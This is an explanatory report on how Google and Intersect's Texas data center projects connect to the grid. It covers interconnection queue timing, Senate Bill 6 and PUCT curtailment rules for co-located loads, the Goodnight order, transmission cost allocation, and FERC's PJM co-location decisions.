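Meitner's solar farm has a proposed operating date of December 2027, 64 months after Intersect's interconnection request. That is no quicker than the national median of just over five years for completed projects. But 28 of those months had already passed when Google became a partner in December 2024. A developer who filed a new request then would, at the same pace, finish in April 2030.

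A newcomer in a hurry might take less time. Intersect's solar contract gave it until May 2025 to tell the transmission company to start building, so it may not have needed all the time it took before then. If the newcomer got a contract in nine months, as the wind farm did, and then needed 36 months to reach operation, it would finish in September 2028, nine months after Meitner. On these assumptions, the early applications saved Google between 9 and 28 months. Intersect had also ordered transformers and secured land and many of its permits, which a newcomer would still have to do.

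Asked how Intersect could deliver so soon, Kimber also credited its head start, pointing to the unusual grid arrangements the company had worked out for its hydrogen projects. Kimber expected competitors to catch up eventually. Other owners of connected sites are already trying something similar. New Project Media's *Hanwha Renewables amends ERCOT interconnection agreement of operational solar farm* describes how the developer changed the agreement for a working 180 MW solar farm in West Texas so that the farm could serve a 110 MW load.

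The co-located design could save more time than the early applications, but only where the grid is short of capacity. In the earlier Batch Zero example, on-site generation let a 500 MW data center run at 360 MW in 2028, when it would otherwise have had no power. Where the grid has 500 MW to spare, the same generation would save no time. Even in the Batch Zero example, the developer needed a generator request already on file, so the benefit depended partly on having a place in the queue.

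Buying Intersect gave Google control of projects that already had places in the queue. Intersect had an estimated 8 to 10 GW in development, and The Information calculates that Google may have paid six times as much per gigawatt as Amazon paid for a solar project in Oregon. But the Oregon seller was bankrupt and Google also acquired Intersect's staff, so the premium doesn't measure what a place in the queue is worth. Axios' *Google parent Alphabet buys data center and energy firm in $4.75B deal* reports that the purchase excluded Intersect's operating plants in Texas and its California projects.

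### Promises and delivery

In December 2024, Google expected the first phase of its first co-located energy project with Intersect to be operating by 2026 and the whole project to be complete in 2027. Quantum, in Haskell County, began operating in June 2026, according to Intersect's website, so the energy project met its first deadline. Intersect has supported Haskell's emergency services since 2023, which suggests that Quantum, too, was under way before the partnership.

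The data center is behind Kimber's schedule. In early 2025 Kimber told Latitude Media that a "very sizable" data center from the Google partnership would come online in 2026, apparently meaning Haskell. In June 2026 Intersect said that construction there had recently begun, and its website still used the same wording in November. If construction takes the usual 18 to 24 months, the building would be ready between about December 2027 and June 2028. Until the data center opens, Intersect can sell power from the solar farm and batteries only through the grid.

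Google and Intersect announced the start of construction at Meitner in June 2026 but did not give the data center's size or opening date. Kimber had said that the first gigawatt-scale phases in the Panhandle could start by the end of 2027 or early 2028. The wind and solar farms are roughly on that schedule. Their in-service date was October 2027 in the amended grid agreements and is December 2027 in the queue data, although Cleanview's *Meitner Solar* now lists June 2028 for the solar farm. According to Intersect's application for a local tax break, the first phase of the data center would not operate until late 2028, nearly four years after Google became a partner and more than six years after Intersect first asked to connect the site.

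## Which grid constraints remain with generation on site

A site with its own power plant still needs much of the same equipment as an ordinary grid connection. Buyers have reported waits of about four years for large transformers, which change the voltage between the power plant, the data center and the transmission line. On-site generation can increase the number of transformers a developer has to buy, since the wind and solar farms need their own. Reported waits for large gas turbines are five to seven years, so one ordered today would arrive between late 2031 and late 2033. ERCOT expects the first 765 kV lines to be in service by then.

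Developers avoid these waits by ordering early and choosing smaller machines. Intersect had ordered transformers before Google became its partner, but ordering that early requires a developer to pay deposits before it has a customer. Piston engines and small turbines usually arrive sooner than large turbines because more companies make them, and in greater numbers. That advantage may shrink as more data center developers order them.

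### Gas supply and air permits

Gas engines need a pipeline big enough to supply them all at once. At the efficiency Kimber quoted, 1 GW of engines running for a full day would burn about 0.28 billion cubic feet of gas, nearly twice as much as an efficient combined-cycle plant. The developer has to secure that much pipeline capacity even if the engines run for only a fifth of the year. Gas and grid power can also run short at the same time, as in February 2021, when extreme cold reduced gas production across Texas while ERCOT was ordering power cuts.

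The engines also need air permits. Permits for emergency generators usually limit their running hours, so engines meant to run 1,752 hours a year or more need a broader permit. Kimber's design helps somewhat, because engines that run a fifth of the time emit about a fifth as much as the same engines running constantly. But it doesn't protect a project from a halt in permitting like the one in Texas in fall 2026.

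Google's Goodnight campus is designed for about 1 GW of computing equipment but has only 525 MW of approved grid load. A proposed 933 MW gas plant could supply much of the rest. Trinetti reports that the plant has firm pipeline capacity from December 2026, but that its permits and water supply were still unresolved in late September.

### Senate Bill 6's review of co-located loads

Before 2022, a generator and a large customer in Texas only had to register with ERCOT to share a grid connection, according to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co-location test case*. ERCOT then began requiring a transmission study. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) confirms that this requirement covered data centers beside both planned and existing generators.

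Senate Bill 6 added another review for data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant. When a data center takes over the plant's output, other customers lose supply they relied on. The review covers "net metering" arrangements, in which ERCOT bills the site for the difference between what the plant generates and what the data center uses.

The plant's owner must notify ERCOT. Once ERCOT has all the information it needs, it has 120 days to study the effect on the grid. The PUCT then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions. If it misses the deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. These 180 days are in addition to the ordinary large-load study, which the PUCT says applies equally to co-located data centers.

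According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the PUCT's standard conditions require the data center to be able to cut its entire power use within 30 minutes of an emergency order, without compensation. They also bar it from programs that pay customers to reduce demand. The operator may switch to backup power but can't satisfy the order by paying for generation elsewhere. If the arrangement leaves a shared transmission line carrying at least 25% less power than expected, the owners may have to compensate other customers.

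ERCOT can give the order before it starts cutting off other customers. In explaining the rule in the Texas Register (2026), the PUCT said ERCOT could act when it expected to enter the first level of a grid emergency. That level currently means reserves below 2,500 MW for at least 30 minutes. ERCOT can also act in a local transmission emergency, even if the state as a whole has enough power.

### Do Intersect's new plants escape the review?

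The review covers only operating plants that were registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators by September 1, 2025, according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *Co-Location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*. A trade group for city-owned utilities asked the PUCT to cover later plants too, but the PUCT refused because that would exceed its authority. Extending the review to new plants would therefore probably require another law.

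The review does not cover Meitner's wind and solar farms, which are not due to operate until late 2027 at the earliest. It probably does not cover Quantum either, which began operating in June 2026. Coverage under the PUCT's rule depends on a plant's registration rather than its operation, so the list of covered plants that ERCOT filed in September 2025 would show whether Quantum is included.

The statute also exempts plants whose majority owner is the data center customer's parent company, but only if the parent owned them by January 1, 2025. Alphabet bought Intersect more than a year after that date, so it missed the exemption. Common ownership may still help with another Texas rule, which bars generators from selling power directly to consumers and so requires the local utility to take part in the sale. If Alphabet owns both the power plant and the data center, its lawyers can argue that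 no sale takes place behind the meter.

Even without the review, a grid-connected data center has to accept emergency curtailment under other parts of the law. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes two such rules. When ERCOT orders power cuts, utilities must be able to cut off most large customers connected after 2025. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy in the market, it can also require data centers with backup generators to run them or reduce their power use. The second rule doesn't override emissions limits, so an operator whose permit doesn't allow the generators to run would have to reduce its power use.

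These rules are milder than the conditions on existing plants because they take effect later in an emergency. A data center at Meitner could therefore keep running on grid power in some emergencies that would shut down Goodnight. Any developer that used new generation would have the same advantage.

### The Goodnight order

The Goodnight case tested how far the PUCT would take these conditions. The 265.5 MW wind farm there began operating in 2024 and belongs to a separate company. In April 2026, commissioners voted 5-0 to let a first data center load share the wind farm's connection (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). That load was 265 MW, and in late July the PUCT approved a second of 260 MW, bringing the total to 525 MW, about twice the wind farm's maximum output.

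Crusoe and Ensign, the company that took over as the data center customer, argued that the second load should not face full curtailment. They said the first load's obligation to shut down in an emergency already made up for the wind farm's capacity. ERCOT replied that exempting the second load from full curtailment would let developers pair a huge data center with a token generator, leaving most of the demand outside ERCOT's control.

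Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins. Before the data centers existed, all 200 MW would have reached the grid. With both loads at full power, the campus uses all of it and draws another 325 MW from the grid. If only the first load shuts down, the second still uses the 200 MW and draws 60 MW more. The wind power reaches the grid only if both loads shut down.

The PUCT relied on this reasoning, which is weaker on a calm night. If the wind farm is producing nothing, shutting down the campus frees as much as 525 MW of grid power but no wind power. The rule then works as an unpaid emergency cut in demand. Ensign complained that it gave ERCOT "a massive, free ancillary service", meaning a grid service that other providers are paid to supply.

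The developers also argued that the law protects only "dispatchable" capacity, which an operator can turn up on command, and that wind doesn't qualify. But the statute separately lets the PUCT require a co-located customer to reduce its power use. Crusoe warned that shutting down in less than an hour could damage servers and lose work in progress. The PUCT decided that the grid's needs came first and that the developers had accepted the risk in return for a faster connection.

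The final order requires both loads to be able to shut down within 30 minutes, though ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. The PUCT will review the conditions after three to five years. ERCOT found no lines that the arrangement would leave underused, so the developers don't owe compensation for that.

Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that this kind of site "now essentially requires full backup capacity". Talley later told Utility Dive that full backup meant enough to run without the grid for a meaningful time, but called it an untested assumption and pointed to Amazon and Vistra's pending application for a data center beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. An operator could instead accept occasional shutdowns, which might cost less than 525 MW of backup if emergencies are rare.

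Intersect's sites differ because the company is building new generation for them, so existing customers don't lose a plant's output. Meitner's plan also includes gas, which could keep some or all of the data center running when ERCOT orders it off the grid. The Goodnight order therefore doesn't determine the conditions for Meitner, but it suggests that the PUCT will put reliability ahead of a developer's schedule where the law lets it choose.

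### Who pays for the backup connection?

A data center that rarely uses the grid still depends on it when its own plant fails. Texas divides most transmission costs according to customers' demand at the moment ERCOT's demand peaks in each of June, July, August and September. An operator that runs on-site engines at those four moments could use the grid for the rest of the year and pay almost nothing toward these costs.

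With transmission costs of about $5 billion a year and peak demand of 85.5 GW, a 500 MW data center drawing all its power from the grid at peak times would pay about $29 million a year. If it avoided the charge, other customers would have to cover it. Developers can argue that a customer who stays off the grid at peak times reduces the need for new lines. That is a good reason to lower the charge, but a weak reason to waive it if the utility still has to keep capacity ready in case the on-site generation fails.

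Senate Bill 6's sponsors said the law set a minimum transmission charge for customers with on-site generation. But the final text left the PUCT to examine how much of the transmission cost these customers should not be able to avoid, and gave it until December 31, 2026 to change the rules. A higher charge probably wouldn't make a site like Meitner uneconomical. At Kimber's prices, the chips in a 500 MW data center would lose $29 million of their value in about half a week.

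The effect on reliability depends on whether the site's generation runs when the grid is short of power. Meitner's planned wind and solar farms would on average produce less than the data center would use at full power, so the project would add more demand than supply. Its net demand would still be much smaller than that of a data center without generation. The data center would use power on windy afternoons that might otherwise congest the transmission lines out of the Panhandle, but it would compete with other customers for grid power on still nights unless batteries or gas engines supplied it.

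On-site gas would do more for the grid in those hours, but the engines might have been built anyway. If a utility wanted the same equipment and had to wait for it, the data center gained power partly by delaying supply to the utility's customers. This is less of a concern with new wind and solar farms.

### Flexible connections instead of full on-site supply

A developer may be able to connect early without generating most of its own power. It can take grid power nearly all the time and use batteries or generators, or reduce computing, during the few hours when the grid can't supply it. Texas's PCLR option is one version of this approach.

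Brancucci and colleagues, from the software companies Camus and encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab, tested the idea at six candidate sites in one utility's territory in PJM. They used encoord's model to estimate how much power the lines could deliver to a 500 MW data center each hour of the year. The Princeton team modeled whether the region would have enough generation, and Camus worked out the cheapest mix of on-site equipment for each site.

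Four of the six sites had too little transmission capacity, and all six faced a regional shortage of generation. Even so, grid power was available for more than 99% of the year. At those four sites, transmission limits required cuts in grid power for 7 to 35 hours a year, in events lasting 4 to 16 hours. Generation shortages added about 32 hours, mostly in extreme weather. The data centers needed on-site resources for 40 to 70 hours a year, compared with at least 1,752 hours for a Panhandle site running mainly on wind, solar and batteries.

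The study's main claim is that this approach would let data centers reach full operation three to five years sooner. That saving is the difference between the five to seven years Brancucci and colleagues assumed for major transmission upgrades and the two years they assumed for building a data center and its basic grid connection. They acknowledge that actual upgrade times range from two to ten years, so some sites would gain much less.

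The data center would also have to secure enough generating capacity for the part of its demand that the grid guarantees. The study assumes that a new power plant takes about five years to get through PJM's queue, so a data center opening in two years would need to contract with a project already in it or use on-site equipment. An early queue position would be valuable, as it is at Intersect's sites, and there may not be enough suitable projects for every data center.

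Google funded the study, reviewed it before publication, and would benefit from rules that let data centers connect sooner. The study used real transmission data, so its hourly results are more credible than a general estimate, but they come from six sites in one territory. If many data centers used the same spare capacity, each would face more hours of curtailment.

PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the region's electricity market for problems, wanted a stricter rule. In a November 2025 complaint, it asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centers only when it had enough transmission and generation to serve them reliably. The monitor had also proposed a queue where large loads would wait until PJM had that capacity, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. Under such a rule, a data center couldn't connect early just by promising to shut down during shortages.

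Brancucci and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this objection by requiring the data center to bring capacity for its guaranteed demand. Their modeling also suggests that the remaining cuts would be short enough for on-site equipment to cover. The monitor's concern still applies if the promised generation arrives late or backup equipment fails in severe weather, when most of the generation shortages occur. FERC unanimously denied the complaint because the monitor hadn't proved that PJM's existing rules were unlawful (NYSRC, *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint*, 2026), but the decision didn't establish that PJM has enough power for the new data centers.

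### Co-location rules outside Texas

PJM, whose grid covers parts of 13 states, expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. Until recently, developers there couldn't tell what steps a co-located data center had to take, because utilities handled such requests differently from one another.

In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules and offer three new kinds of transmission service (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026). The first is an interim service, which PJM may interrupt, for customers waiting for grid upgrades. The second lets customers that need only limited backup reserve a fixed amount of firm grid power. The third provides grid power only when capacity is available.

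A 500 MW data center with 400 MW of on-site gas generation could reserve 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would plan for only that amount. If the gas plant failed, the operator would have to reduce computing or use other backup, because drawing more than 100 MW would bring a penalty. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that a smaller reservation could avoid costly grid upgrades and the resulting delays.

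FERC approved key terms for these services in June 2026. It agreed with developers that making every co-located customer pay for full service could lead to unnecessary upgrades. Commissioner Judy Chang supported the decision but warned that data centers taking little or no transmission service could shift costs to other customers. FERC put off deciding whether to add a "grid reliance" charge until it had seen how the new services worked.

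The same day, FERC told PJM to justify or change its rules for large loads that are not co-located. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC asked whether data centers willing to limit their grid use should have similar options. It also raised the possibility of special terms for a generator near a data center, for example within two substations, so that developers could build the two on separate sites.

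On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads, including interim service and rules for data centers that bring new capacity. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the proposal to curtail customers that lack matching new generation intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, PJM proposed studying large loads and generators together in a single one-year review. That could help a developer building both, but FERC would have to approve the proposal.

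For now, a data center beside a power plant has a clearer route to limited grid service in PJM than one without on-site generation. But a new grid-connected plant must still go through PJM's generator queue, which is slower than Texas's connect-and-manage process. Much of PJM also has weaker wind and sun than the Panhandle, so a similar site there would need more land or more gas.

Intersect's design would probably transfer more easily to the windy plains north of Texas, where the Southwest Power Pool operates much of the grid. FERC has praised that operator's efforts to connect large loads and nearby generation. But a developer starting there now would lack the grid agreements that Intersect secured for Meitner in 2024.
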